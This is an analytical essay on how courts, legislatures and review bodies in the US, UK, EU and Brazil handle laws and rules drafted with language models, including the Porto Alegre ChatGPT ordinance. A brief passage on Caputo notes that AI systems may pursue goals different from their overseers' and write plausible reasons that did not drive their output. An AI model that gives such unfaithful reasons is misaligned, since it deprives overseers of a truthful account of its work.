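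He gives an example of what happens when they don't. DOGE staff asked a language model which contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs were not "directly supporting patient care", and it apparently flagged some that provided critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

Coglianese's ozone example is an easy case because the administrator has only a short answer to cite. Suppose instead that the administrator has a model review the health studies, compare four limits and write a 400-page explanation. Current models can do far more of this than a chatbot answering from memory. If the result is accurate and complete, it contains everything a court looks for. Coglianese would still want officials to validate it, but a judge who reads only the finished record may not be able to tell whether they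 did.

### How much people must do themselves

Ascher and Lewis of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, try to close this gap in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. They argue that existing law already requires people to do a substantial part of the work.

Courts require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if somebody objects. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that uses a language model should likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. This is persuasive when the model supplies an estimate or a summary on which the rule depends, but less so when staff have made every decision and use the model to tidy their prose, much as they would use a spellchecker, which nobody expects an agency to justify. Ascher and Lewis do not say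 where to draw the line between these uses.

They also argue that an agency must actually deliberate. The Administrative Procedure Act lets it issue a rule only after considering the comments. The D.C. Circuit has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach that duty, and a skewed AI summary should be no better. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to label commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral, according to SEJ. If an agency's staff saw only those labels, they could not tell an engineer's warning about mountain routes from a form letter taking the same position.

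DOGE's plan for cutting regulations would severely test this duty. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis think such a review could well be unlawful, and they are probably right. But these figures are public only because somebody leaked the plan. Without them, the presumption of regularity would favour the agency.

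Ascher and Lewis's argument about prejudgment is weaker. Courts can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", a test so strict that they know of nobody who has met it. They suggest that a model may be unable to question its instructions, and so may have a closed mind in a way that people don't. But the official who signs can change her mind, and she can ask the model to argue the other side.

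Dooling would go further and put people "in the driver's seat". She objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it makes people sound like a safety feature of somebody else's process. DOGE promised a human in the loop and planned for lawyers to spend 30 minutes on each rule. Dooling thinks officials with a legal duty to give reasons breach it if they outsource the writing. But she doesn't expect cabinet secretaries to draft rules themselves, because a rule is the work of the whole agency.

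In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an April 2026 essay for a Harvard law journal, Ascher is more permissive about drafting and would let models write and sharpen text for public documents if staff review it thoroughly. Like Relins and Birks, he is wary of using models for work that is about as hard to check as to do, such as confirming that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. For public comments, he suggests testing the model on the files from past rules by comparing its summaries with what the agency found at the time. He also recommends repeating a question to see whether the model's answers differ.

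This is sensible management, but Ascher says he isn't proposing rules that courts could enforce. An agency could ignore all of it and win in court if its published reasons were good.

Dooling, Ascher and Coglianese would judge an ordinary case differently. Suppose staff analyse the ozone evidence and choose 60 parts per billion, Gemini writes the preamble, and a lawyer spends a week correcting it. Dooling would say the agency had breached its duty, because its own people didn't write the reasons. Ascher would probably accept the preamble if the lawyer's review was thorough. Coglianese would care most about whether the analysis was sound. He also thinks an agency may have to use tools that outperform people in tests, while Dooling thinks algorithms can't make the value judgments that a rule requires.

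Coglianese's view is closest to how courts review rules now. Dooling's would make someone at the agency think through the reasons, but judges would struggle to apply it because a finished preamble seldom shows who wrote which sentence. Ascher and Lewis's standards depend on agencies explaining how they used AI, which many will avoid unless a court or Congress requires it.

### Ministers in the United Kingdom

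British statutes often give a power to "the Secretary of State", though a civil servant usually exercises it. The Court of Appeal approved this practice in 1943, after the government requisitioned a factory from Carltona, a food company, which objected that an official had made the decision. The court held that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

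The Carltona principle covers officials in the minister's department and would be hard to extend to a language model. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for running it. This suggests a minister may need Parliament's permission before letting a machine decide, although Parliament may only have wanted to remove doubt. If a model writes a briefing and a civil servant or minister then decides, Carltona is no obstacle.

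A 1976 case is more directly relevant to the briefing. Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a new council that cancelled plans to abolish selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plans, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a court must consider whether the minister asked himself the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

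A minister can normally meet the Tameside duty to make reasonable inquiries by relying on a briefing from civil servants. If the minister's staff knew that an AI had written the briefing and that nobody had checked its sources, a court might expect further inquiry. But judges generally intervene only when no reasonable minister could have thought the inquiries sufficient. A briefing that looks complete may therefore protect a minister even if it is wrong.

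The Court of Appeal dealt more directly with uninformed approval in 2005, in a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. The judges rejected the government's argument that a minister could be treated as knowing whatever the department's officials knew. Ministers don't have to read everything, but their briefing must include anything the law requires them to consider. The challenge still failed because the law didn't require the minister to consider the details missing from the briefing.

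By the same reasoning, a minister can't claim to have considered a fact that appears only in a chatbot's source material. If the chatbot writes the briefing and omits a factor that the statute requires the minister to consider, the decision may be unlawful. The decision will probably stand if the briefing omits only a better alternative that no law mentions.

People who challenge a British government decision in court can often learn what the briefing contained, because the government must be candid with the court about how it decided. US agencies can usually withhold similar documents as internal deliberation. But a British judge who compares the briefing with the statute won't test whether the minister understood the briefing.

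### Statutes and ordinances

Legislators have none of these duties. Dooling found that US regulators have a stronger legal obligation to write out their reasons than judges or legislators do. The Transportation Department has to explain why if it lets railroads inspect brakes less often, but Congress can make the same change by statute without giving a reason.

US courts can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution, but they don't ask whether the members who voted for it had read it. Since 1892 the Supreme Court has accepted the signatures of the two chambers' presiding officers as proof that Congress passed a bill. It held in 1993 that an ordinary economic law can rest on "rational speculation" without evidence. British courts likewise refuse to investigate how Parliament passed an act. A bill that Claude wrote and nobody read would therefore be valid law if enough members voted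 for it. The usual justification for this deference is that voters can remove legislators, but voters will rarely know which bills their representatives understood.

City ordinances get a little more scrutiny, because state law often requires councils to follow certain steps. Kingsland's data centre ordinance was open to challenge because the city hadn't held a hearing. A council member had also voted for it without knowing who wrote it, but that didn't matter legally.

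### What courts catch and what they miss

Courts are good at catching missing reasons and unanswered comments. For example, the accident figures in the draft brake rule leave out steep mountain routes. If a rail union points this out and the department issues the rule without replying, a court will probably send it back. The department therefore has a reason to read the comments, even if the Secretary doesn't read them.

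If nobody raises the mountain routes during the comment period, a judge may never consider the mistake, because courts often refuse to hear objections that challengers didn't first make to the agency. Someone also has to be willing to pay for a lawsuit.

In the hardest case, the union comments and Gemini drafts a good reply that cites real data and explains over two pages why mountain routes don't change the result. The Secretary signs without reading it. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions, so the court will probably uphold the rule. The public may be no worse off if the reply is correct, but neither the Secretary nor the judge is likely to find an error that only a brake engineer would spot.

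Reasoned decision-making used to give some protection, because staff who spent months writing several hundred pages of explanation had many chances to discover that the policy didn't work. A judge who saw a detailed explanation could fairly infer that somebody had thought about the problem. That inference is much weaker when a model can write the explanation in 20 minutes, but courts have no settled way to take this into account.

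## Disclosure, records and bans

Governments can require drafters to disclose their use of AI, require them to keep records of it, or ban it. Disclosure and records may help by letting other people find faults in a draft and tell the approver, though they don't make the approver any better at judging it. Legislatures have long relied on reports from other people in this way to control agencies that know more than they do.

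### How procedures make up for missing expertise

Congress creates expert agencies partly because its members don't understand subjects such as brake design. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways to oversee these agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for trouble itself, for example by auditing a sample of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what the agency does and complain if they dislike it. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because the people affected do most of the searching.

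In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast extended this idea to administrative procedure. An agency that must publish a proposal, take comments and answer them can't surprise Congress with a finished policy. Opponents have time to organise, and legislators learn from them which rules will cause trouble. A Secretary of Transportation can likewise learn from the rail union about problems with a brake rule.

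But a fire alarm works only if somebody notices the problem and has the means to complain. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the US government changed the way Medicare pays doctors, and found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. That is only one reform, but it suggests that Congress can't count on a comment procedure to help the people it intends to benefit.

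An approver also has to decide which warnings to believe. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) addresses the dispute over whether legislators who delegate to experts in effect give up control. A warning is more credible if it comes from someone who shares the approver's aims or would lose something by exaggerating.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies these lessons to AI systems that help govern AI, for example by setting the risk level at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation. Such a system resembles an agency because it may know more than its overseers and pursue different goals. Courts can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the evidence, even if they can't tell whether it made the right decision. Caputo would also require AI systems to give reasons, follow set procedures, take public comments into account,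 and leave some especially important decisions to people.

Caputo calls this analysis preliminary. The comparison is weakest on reasons, because a language model can easily write plausible reasons that had no effect on its draft. Caputo suggests that researchers may learn to inspect a model's workings well enough to know its reasons better than we know human officials' reasons. A city council can't inspect a model this way today, but it can ask to see the prompts its staff wrote.

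### Four kinds of record

| Record | What a lay approver can learn | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that AI was used | That someone should ask who checked the draft | It means little if every draft has one |
| Prompts and model version | Which provisions nobody at the agency asked for | Staff can leave out sessions |
| Log of checks and changes | Which parts nobody checked | Staff can invent it afterwards |
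| List of rejected options | What else the government could do | The drafter may list only weak options |

A notice takes the least effort of these measures, but the rules requiring one can have large gaps. When organisations publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest, the EU's AI Act requires them to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could therefore publish an AI-written consultation paper without a notice because an official had approved it, even if that official couldn't judge it.

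Prompts show whether the official asked for a balanced analysis or for reasons to repeal a rule, and whether a number in the draft came from the official or the model. A technical adviser who knows the model version can look up its test results or repeat the request. Officials may object that prompts contain confidential facts or candid advice. That is a fair reason not to publish everything, but not a reason to withhold the full prompts from the approver.

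A list of rejected options helps approvers notice omissions, especially if staff write some of it before they consult the model.

### AlgorithmWatch's three principles

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of algorithms on society, published guidelines in June 2026 for politicians and officials who use chatbots. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh complain that existing guidelines tell people to check AI output without explaining what to look for beyond false facts and obvious bias. They give the example of a chatbot that recommends congestion charges in one answer and better public transport in another. Both are defensible, but the first favours efficiency and the second fairness.

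Their three principles are:

1. Treat every chatbot output as a first draft that reflects choices you didn't make.
2. Show how you challenged or accepted those choices.
3. As an organisation, learn to use AI by recording and discussing experiences together.

Suppose a city council wants to allow outdoor dining, and a city employee asks a chatbot for an ordinance without giving any details. One paragraph of the draft reads:

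> A restaurant may place tables on the sidewalk until 10 p.m. if it leaves a clear path at least four feet wide. The city shall revoke its permit after three verified complaints in one year.

Under the first principle, the employee would treat the closing time, the width and the number of complaints as choices that nobody at the city has made yet. She might ask the chatbot again on behalf of a wheelchair user, a restaurant owner and someone who lives upstairs, and see what changes. The guidelines also recommend methods that don't involve AI, so she might phone a local disability group and learn that two wheelchairs need about five feet to pass each other.

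For the second principle, Helming and Marsh want a short record that answers three questions, and a named person to check it.

| Question | The employee's record |
| --- | --- |
| What did the chatbot contribute? | The closing time, the width of the path and the three-complaint rule |
| What did we accept, and what did we doubt? | We kept 10 p.m. because it matches the city's noise rules. We widened the path to five feet on the disability group's advice. |
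| Did we consider other options? | A fine before revocation, so that one angry neighbour can't close a restaurant's terrace. The council should choose. |

A council member needs no expertise to use this record. She can see that the complaint rule is still open and that the employee hasn't mentioned asking any restaurants.

Under the third principle, the employee's team would meet occasionally to compare a sample of drafts with their records. If the three-complaint rule appeared in four unrelated ordinances, the team would know to question it. Helming and Marsh also warn teams not to mistake similar chatbot answers for agreement.

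The guidelines provide for checking time better than the official rules described earlier, because they tell organisations to plan time for the checks even under pressure. They also tell the person who clears a document to send it back if it has no record. But a record mostly shows what the employee thought to question. If she doesn't know that the city's fire trucks need a wider gap, her record will look just as good even though it omits this. She could also ask the chatbot to write the record.

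### Porto Alegre's secret experiment

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. The city council has published his one-sentence prompt, the model version (GPT-3.5) and the resulting text beside a later revision.

ChatGPT wrote eight articles and a justification that broke off mid-sentence because of a length limit. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting office told him. His office then got a complete justification from ChatGPT.

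*Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that Rosário presented the bill without changing a word. The drafting office, however, fitted the text into the city's 1987 law on water services, deleted an article that let the water department issue further rules, and replaced "property owner" with "user of the service". The last change probably extends the protection to tenants who pay for their own water.

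Three provisions that Rosário hadn't asked for remained in the final law, the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993, de 23 de novembro de 2023* (2023). The department must replace a stolen meter within 30 days. If it is late, it can't charge for water during the time without a meter. It can still charge for the new meter if the user negligently failed to protect the old one.

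Read literally, the law lets the department charge for the whole period if it replaces the meter on day 30, but for none of it if it does so on day 31. To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a reprint from *The Wall Street Journal*, quotes Rosário's reaction to the deadline: "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" The law also doesn't say what a user must do to protect a meter.

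Two more groups examined the bill before the vote. The council's lawyers found it lawful in *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023) and expressly left its merits to the councillors. They also noted, citing court decisions, that water users are normally responsible for looking after their meters. ChatGPT's justification had presented this as the department's settled responsibility. The lawyers thought a law could shift the responsibility, so the bill was valid, but one of its main arguments was misleading.

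The constitution and justice committee then approved the bill 7–0, with Rosário voting. Its opinion, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023), covers the council's legal power to pass the bill but does not address whether 30 days is realistic. The full council passed the bill unanimously in October. Rosário revealed who had written it only after the mayor had signed it.

### What disclosure would have changed

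Rosário told Jeantet and Savarese that if he had revealed ChatGPT's role, the bill "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". If he is right, a notice would have stopped the bill because ChatGPT drafted it, without leading anybody to examine the deadline.

He may be wrong, though. In the same year, California's legislature adopted a resolution on AI that its sponsor openly described as AI-drafted. The state Assembly approved it unanimously, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. But that resolution only expressed support for regulating AI, so legislators had less reason to worry about its wording. Porto Alegre's council president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called Rosário's bill a "dangerous precedent" but changed his mind almost at once, after reading more about the subject. If other politicians get used to AI drafts as quickly, a disclosure notice will soon neither cause a bill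 to fail nor draw much attention to it.

The prompt would have been more useful to the council than a notice. Anyone comparing it with the bill could have seen that the deadline, the free water and the negligence exception all came from ChatGPT. A councillor could then have asked the water department how long it takes to replace a meter and how many meters thieves steal each year. The department knew the answers and would lose money if the deadline was unrealistic, so it was well placed to warn the council. However, Rosário said he had asked the department for help with the bill and got no reply, so the council might have had to delay the vote to get an answer.

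Rosário defended his method by pointing out that councillors often copy laws from other cities. But a councillor who copies another city's 30-day deadline can phone officials there and ask whether it works.

### A chatbot's words in a defence bill summary

Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office accidentally disclosed its use of AI in June 2026, when it left the words "Claude responded" in the summary of her defence bill amendment. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* quotes the summary, which first called the amendment identical to an earlier bill, H.R. 100. The words "Claude responded" came next, followed by a description of the amendment, which would require the Secretary of Defense to designate the military's work at the southern border as a named operation.

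Luna replied that her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar, according to The New Republic. But Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* reports that she had deleted an earlier post in which she seemed to confirm that staff had used AI to edit a bill.

The leftover words show that nobody had read the summary carefully before filing it, but not how much Claude had written. Someone with the saved chat could probably find that out in a minute. Even without the chat, anyone can compare the amendment with H.R. 100. If the two are identical, Claude's work on the summary didn't affect the legal text.

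A rule that made members of Congress disclose their own use of AI would not cover its use by outside groups that send them bills. Gizmodo, citing *Politico*, quotes an anonymous congressional staffer who said that these groups draft bills with Claude or ChatGPT, and that the House's lawyers spend longer fixing such text than they would spend writing it themselves. A member who passes on a lobbyist's bill may not know that a model wrote it, so the rule would also have to cover the people who supply drafts.

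### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026. It would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Two-thirds of each chamber and then the voters would have to approve it.

Krell told NPR that she doesn't want to ban AI from drafting altogether, despite the title of its article, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Legislators could still use it to research, compare and summarise laws. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she said, calling human experience essential to good lawmaking. Under her proposal, a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in it. She didn't explain who would determine this, or how.

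The Porto Alegre law shows how hard the test would be to apply. Rosário chose the purpose of the bill. ChatGPT chose the deadline and the penalty for missing it, but Rosário read the penalty, liked it and kept it, and the council voted for the result. A court could say that ChatGPT had made the important choices, or that people had made them all by approving the text. If approval is enough, any law that somebody voted for would pass the test, and the amendment would require nothing more than sign-off.

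### The case for a complete ban

A complete ban on AI drafting would have several advantages. Someone at the agency or legislature would have to write the text, and people often discover problems as they write. Approvers would have more time for each draft because there would be only as many as staff could write themselves. A ban would also protect drafting skills. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. An approver who can't judge a draft could still enforce the ban if she can find out how staff produced it.

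That last condition is the main difficulty. A finished ordinance seldom shows who wrote it, and 35 councillors in Porto Alegre did not suspect that ChatGPT had written theirs. Rosário hid ChatGPT's role even though no law forbade using it. A ban would give officials a much stronger reason to hide their use and delete their chats, which would destroy the records that outsiders need. An agency could monitor its own computers, but not a councillor's phone.

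Drafting is also hard to define. A ban would have to specify whether an official may ask a model to correct her grammar, shorten a paragraph or suggest a missing definition. FiscalNote, whose clients include government agencies, sells a single platform that tracks bills and helps draft them. Calo said such laws need precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom".

Striking down AI-written laws would punish the people those laws protect. If Brazil had such a rule, Porto Alegre's residents could lose their protection from meter charges because Rosário used a chatbot. Cary Coglianese told NPR that AI might reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, and a ban would give up that possible benefit. A ban would be hardest on legislators without staff.

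A council could instead make the sponsor of a bill explain every number, deadline and exception in it, whoever wrote them. This would be easier to enforce than a ban because councillors could question the sponsor in public before the vote. If the sponsor's only explanation for a provision was that ChatGPT suggested it, the council would have good reason to postpone the vote.

### Whether disclosure improves scrutiny

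The experiments described earlier give little support for using a notice alone, because general warnings didn't reliably make people better at finding faults. The evidence for written reasons is better, which supports a log that reviewers fill in as they work. A log completed from memory at the end of the review may not help, because reviewers have already made their decisions by then.

Records also help outsiders. Kingsland's released chat logs let a reporter trace faults the council had missed, and Porto Alegre's published comparison lets anyone see which clauses came from ChatGPT. In both cities, though, the public got the records after the vote. The records would be more useful in the packet council members receive before the vote.

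Officials can come to treat any of these requirements as a formality. Suppose an official spends an extra hour on every draft with an AI notice. If five drafts in 100 have the notice, this adds five hours of work. If 95 do, it adds more than two working weeks, and the official will probably stop doing the extra review. Forms such as Oregon's have a similar weakness, because a reviewer can make the same declaration about every document.

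Staff are more likely to keep honest records if they expect somebody to use them. The official could pick five of the 100 drafts at random and ask the employee responsible for each to explain one provision and how they checked it. At 15 minutes per draft, these spot checks would take an hour and a quarter. An employee who had let a chatbot write the log would often struggle to answer. But an employee who believed a bad estimate of derailments might explain it very well, and an official who knew nothing about brakes would have no way to tell that the estimate was bad.

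## Expert review between the draft and the signature

An official who can't recognise a bad estimate of derailments can ask an expert to read the draft first. Expert review addresses the third premise of the argument against sign-off, that nothing else in the process finds the faults. Governments already employ expert reviewers, but few of them can stop a bad draft, and they would face a surge of AI-written text before the minister did.

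| Reviewer | What its staff read | What they can do about a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US House Office of the Legislative Counsel | Bills and amendments | Advise the member and rewrite the text if the member agrees |
| Congressional Research Service | Bills, and whatever members ask about | Tell members |
| White House regulatory review office | Significant federal rules and their economic analysis | Return the rule to the agency |
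| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Impact assessments for proposed laws | Hold up the proposal until the department revises its assessment |
| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | Assessments of options and impacts | Publish a red rating |

The White House office has the most direct power. A 1993 executive order normally gives it up to 90 days to review a significant rule and allows it to return the rule to the agency with written reasons. Its economists know how to question a cost estimate. But the office serves the president, and if the president wants railroads to inspect brakes less often, its staff have little motive to look for reasons against the change.

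The Congressional Research Service has no such conflict, but it has few people for this work. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told senators that 12 staff handle the summaries of more than 14,000 bills, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. That is almost 1,200 bills each. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation puts the backlog at thousands of bills. AI hasn't cleared the backlog, since fewer than 3% of the AI summaries in the service's test met its standards.

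### The House drafting office

AI-drafted bills most often get expert review in the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Its head described the workload to a House subcommittee in April 2025 (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). During the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. Members introduced only 10,564 bills, so about two-thirds of the drafts were never introduced. The amendments often come in a rush. Members filed more than 1,387 to one defence bill, which grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484 after the House agreed to 338 of them.

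The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025. Their average experience fell by 22%, from 15.5 years to 12.1, because most of the new attorneys were beginners. The office's combined experience still rose, from about 730 years to 880.

A difficult tax bill needs someone who knows tax law very well, and two beginners can't replace her. Burke's percentages imply that the number of attorneys with at least 30 years of service fell from about nine to about seven, while the number with less than ten rose from about 19 to 41. He also described a "training bottleneck", which arises because the specialists who draft in a field must also teach newcomers. To ease it, the office was rehiring four former attorneys that year, out of 11 hires in total.

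In August 2026 *Politico* reported that AI was making the office's job harder, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises the findings and compares them with Burke's newer testimony, from March 2026, when the office had 78 attorneys. One person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch. Another gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme.

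The adviser's claim is plausible, but it is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have timed the work. Lawyers may also remember the bad AI drafts without realising that a model wrote some of the good ones too. Burke was more careful in his own testimony, quoted by The Next Web. He wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review.

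*Politico* also reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be wholly AI-written. So far, the evidence concerns the burden on the office rather than bad laws. But a bill in which a model supplied only the faulty definition of "state" wouldn't count as wholly AI-written.

Repairing a draft can take longer than writing one from scratch, even though the attorney can always throw the draft away, probably because she first has to work out what it was for. If a bill gives people a tax deduction, she can't tell whether the member wanted a deduction or the model happened to produce one, so she has to ask the member.

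Congress used to settle such questions before anybody wrote the text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the process used by Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members first agreed on the policy in plain language. Hussey then questioned their staff about its consequences and alternatives, and he and a colleague wrote the statute only after that. The House tax committee gave up this order in the mid-1990s, when it began to require statutory language before its markups. The decline began before AI, but AI lets an office produce a complete bill before anyone has asked about its consequences or alternatives.

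### The arithmetic of review

The most quoted figure about the office is a 72% rise in requests, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of 2023 to 5,623 in the first 60 days of 2025. If the same attorneys work the same hours, they have about 42% less time for each request.

However, the surge didn't last. Requests in the first 13 months rose 5.7% from the earlier Congress to the later one, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to The Next Web. Without the first 60 days of each Congress, they fell about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. So members seem to have sent many of their requests earlier. BPC Action, the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, asked Congress to give the office more money because requests "have skyrocketed". The office may well need the money, but a 5.7% rise over 13 months doesn't support that reason for it.

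The office grew from 68 attorneys in 2024 to 78, while requests rose 5.7%, so on average each request could have received about 8% more time. Without the new staff, each would have received about 5% less.

AI drafts could quickly use up that 8% margin. Suppose repairing one takes 50% longer than handling an ordinary request. The margin is gone once one request in six is an AI draft, and if half are, the office has about 13% less time than it needs. Counting requests would not reveal this, so the office should record how many hours each one takes and whether a model wrote the text.

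### Triage, limits and drafting standards

An office that can't read every request closely has to decide which ones to read less closely. Suppose it has 1,000 hours, which used to cover 100 requests at ten hours each, but it now receives 172 requests. Of these, 34 are high-stakes, 68 are ordinary and 70 are low-stakes. The table shows the hours each request gets.

| Method | High-stakes | Ordinary | Low-stakes |
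| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal time for all | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Full time for high-stakes requests, the rest shared equally | 10 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The same, but only half an hour of formatting for low-stakes requests | 10 | 9.2 | 0.5 |

The last method almost restores the old standard for every bill that matters, and the House office has adopted something like it. Burke told the subcommittee about a new "formatting only" track, in which attorneys put a client's text into the proper form without legal review. He reasoned that proposals serve various legitimate goals and that not every client wants a full review. A bill introduced to make a point that will never get a vote probably doesn't need a full review.

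This arrangement is weak because the client chooses the track. A congressional aide with a fluent draft from Claude may be the person least likely to think it needs a lawyer, and the formatted bill will look like one that a lawyer has checked. The House could reduce the danger by printing "no legal review" on such bills and requiring a full review before a committee takes one up. By the time of that review, though, the sponsor may have promised voters a particular wording. Some low-stakes drafts also contain faults that matter to the people affected, as Kingsland's $25 fee did, so reviewers should read a random sample of them in full.

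A single review queue for everything can cause long delays. Wilson writes that the House gives every request for new software the same security review, whatever its risk, and that approval can take more than a year. She proposes a fast route for minor updates and a full review for tools that handle sensitive data.

A limit on submissions would act more directly. The House has 435 members and six non-voting delegates, so the office prepared an average of 69 bills for each of them in the 118th Congress. A limit of 50 per member would have cut the total by at least 28%, and by more if some members asked for fewer than 50. It would also make members consider which bills they wanted most. But members don't have to use the office, so one who had reached the limit could introduce a chatbot's text directly, and the House would have less expert review than before.

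Drafting standards seem more promising. Before accepting statutory text, the office could ask for a plain-language page explaining what should change, for whom and under which existing law, along with the name of an aide who can answer questions. This would bring back some of Hussey's method. A model can fill in the page as easily as it writes the bill, so the conversation with the aide matters more than the page. If the aide doesn't know whether the member wants a tax credit or a deduction, the attorney can stop after ten minutes instead of ten hours.

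### The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews impact assessments, in which a department explains the problem, compares the options and estimates the costs. The board has nine full-time members, four of them from outside the Commission. Its *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes the procedure. A department normally submits its draft four weeks before a meeting. Every member reads the whole draft, and together they send back a list of weaknesses. After discussing the draft with the department for about an hour, they give an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative.

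If the board gives a negative opinion, the department must revise and resubmit its assessment. According to the European Commission, after a second negative opinion only the vice-president responsible can put the proposal to the commissioners, who then decide whether to go ahead. The board can't question a proposal's political aims.

In 2023 the board gave negative first opinions on 42% of assessments (21 of 50), up from 34% the year before. From 2016 to 2023 it gave 165 negative first opinions on 434 assessments, but only nine second negative opinions. Departments nearly always improve an assessment enough to pass.

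The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's first opinions on two recent proposals were negative. One was the Industrial Accelerator Act, a law to support industry. After the department resubmitted its work in October 2025, the Board let the proposal proceed on condition of further changes, in *Impact assessment report accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Accelerator Act*. The other was the Digital Networks Act. In its later opinion, *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act*, the Board told the department to cut repetitions and inconsistencies and shorten the report. The Commission has since proposed both laws.

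The Commission can also overrule the board. In 2022 it proposed a directive that would make large companies look for human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers, even though the board had given the proposal two negative opinions. Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026) lists the board's complaints about this directive and a related one on company reporting, including weak reasons for legislating and too little analysis of small firms. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back both directives in a package called Omnibus I.

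The changes to the reporting directive dealt with problems the board had raised, but they are poor evidence that the board was right to fault the original analysis, because lobbying may have driven them. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) argue in *By invitation only*, a report for Transparency International EU, that large companies and US-linked interests had too much influence on the Omnibus I package. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the package, so the board had none to review.

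That gap is the board's main weakness. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 48 proposals in 2025 that came from the Commission's work programme and went through the ordinary legislative procedure. Only 23 had an impact assessment. For another 23, the Commission instead published a staff paper within three months. None of the year's 741 delegated and implementing acts, the detailed rules that fill in EU laws, had an impact assessment. Most of these acts are routine, but they are the EU texts most like US regulations. If a model drafted one, the board would probably never see the analysis behind it.

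The board reads assessments, not the final legal text, which politicians can still change after its review. Bruegel reports that the European Parliament and the Council have assessed at most a handful of their own amendments. A late amendment written with a chatbot would therefore miss the expert review that the original proposal had.

### The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee

Britain's committee, made up of economists and generalists from business and universities, rates the evidence for new regulations green or red. A red rating means "not fit for purpose", but the government can still go ahead with the regulation.

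The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. Only 70% were rated green when departments first submitted them. After revision, 95% were green and six were red. The housing department did worst, with 60% of its first submissions unfit, followed by the Home Office with 50%. The Department for Transport did best, but one in seven of its first submissions was still unfit. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) found only 41% of Swedish assessments acceptable.

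These figures show how weak human drafting can be. They also suggest that expert review works, because the British assessments improved so much after the committee criticised them. But a department can improve its assessment without reconsidering its policy. If reviewers say it ignored an alternative, it can study the alternative seriously or write three pages dismissing it. A language model makes dismissing it much easier, and the revised assessment may then get a green rating.

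The Regulatory Policy Committee has partly anticipated this problem. *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025) explains that the committee now examines proposals earlier and concentrates on the reasons for acting and the choice of options. At that stage, a department can still change its mind and reviewers have a chance to notice a missing option.

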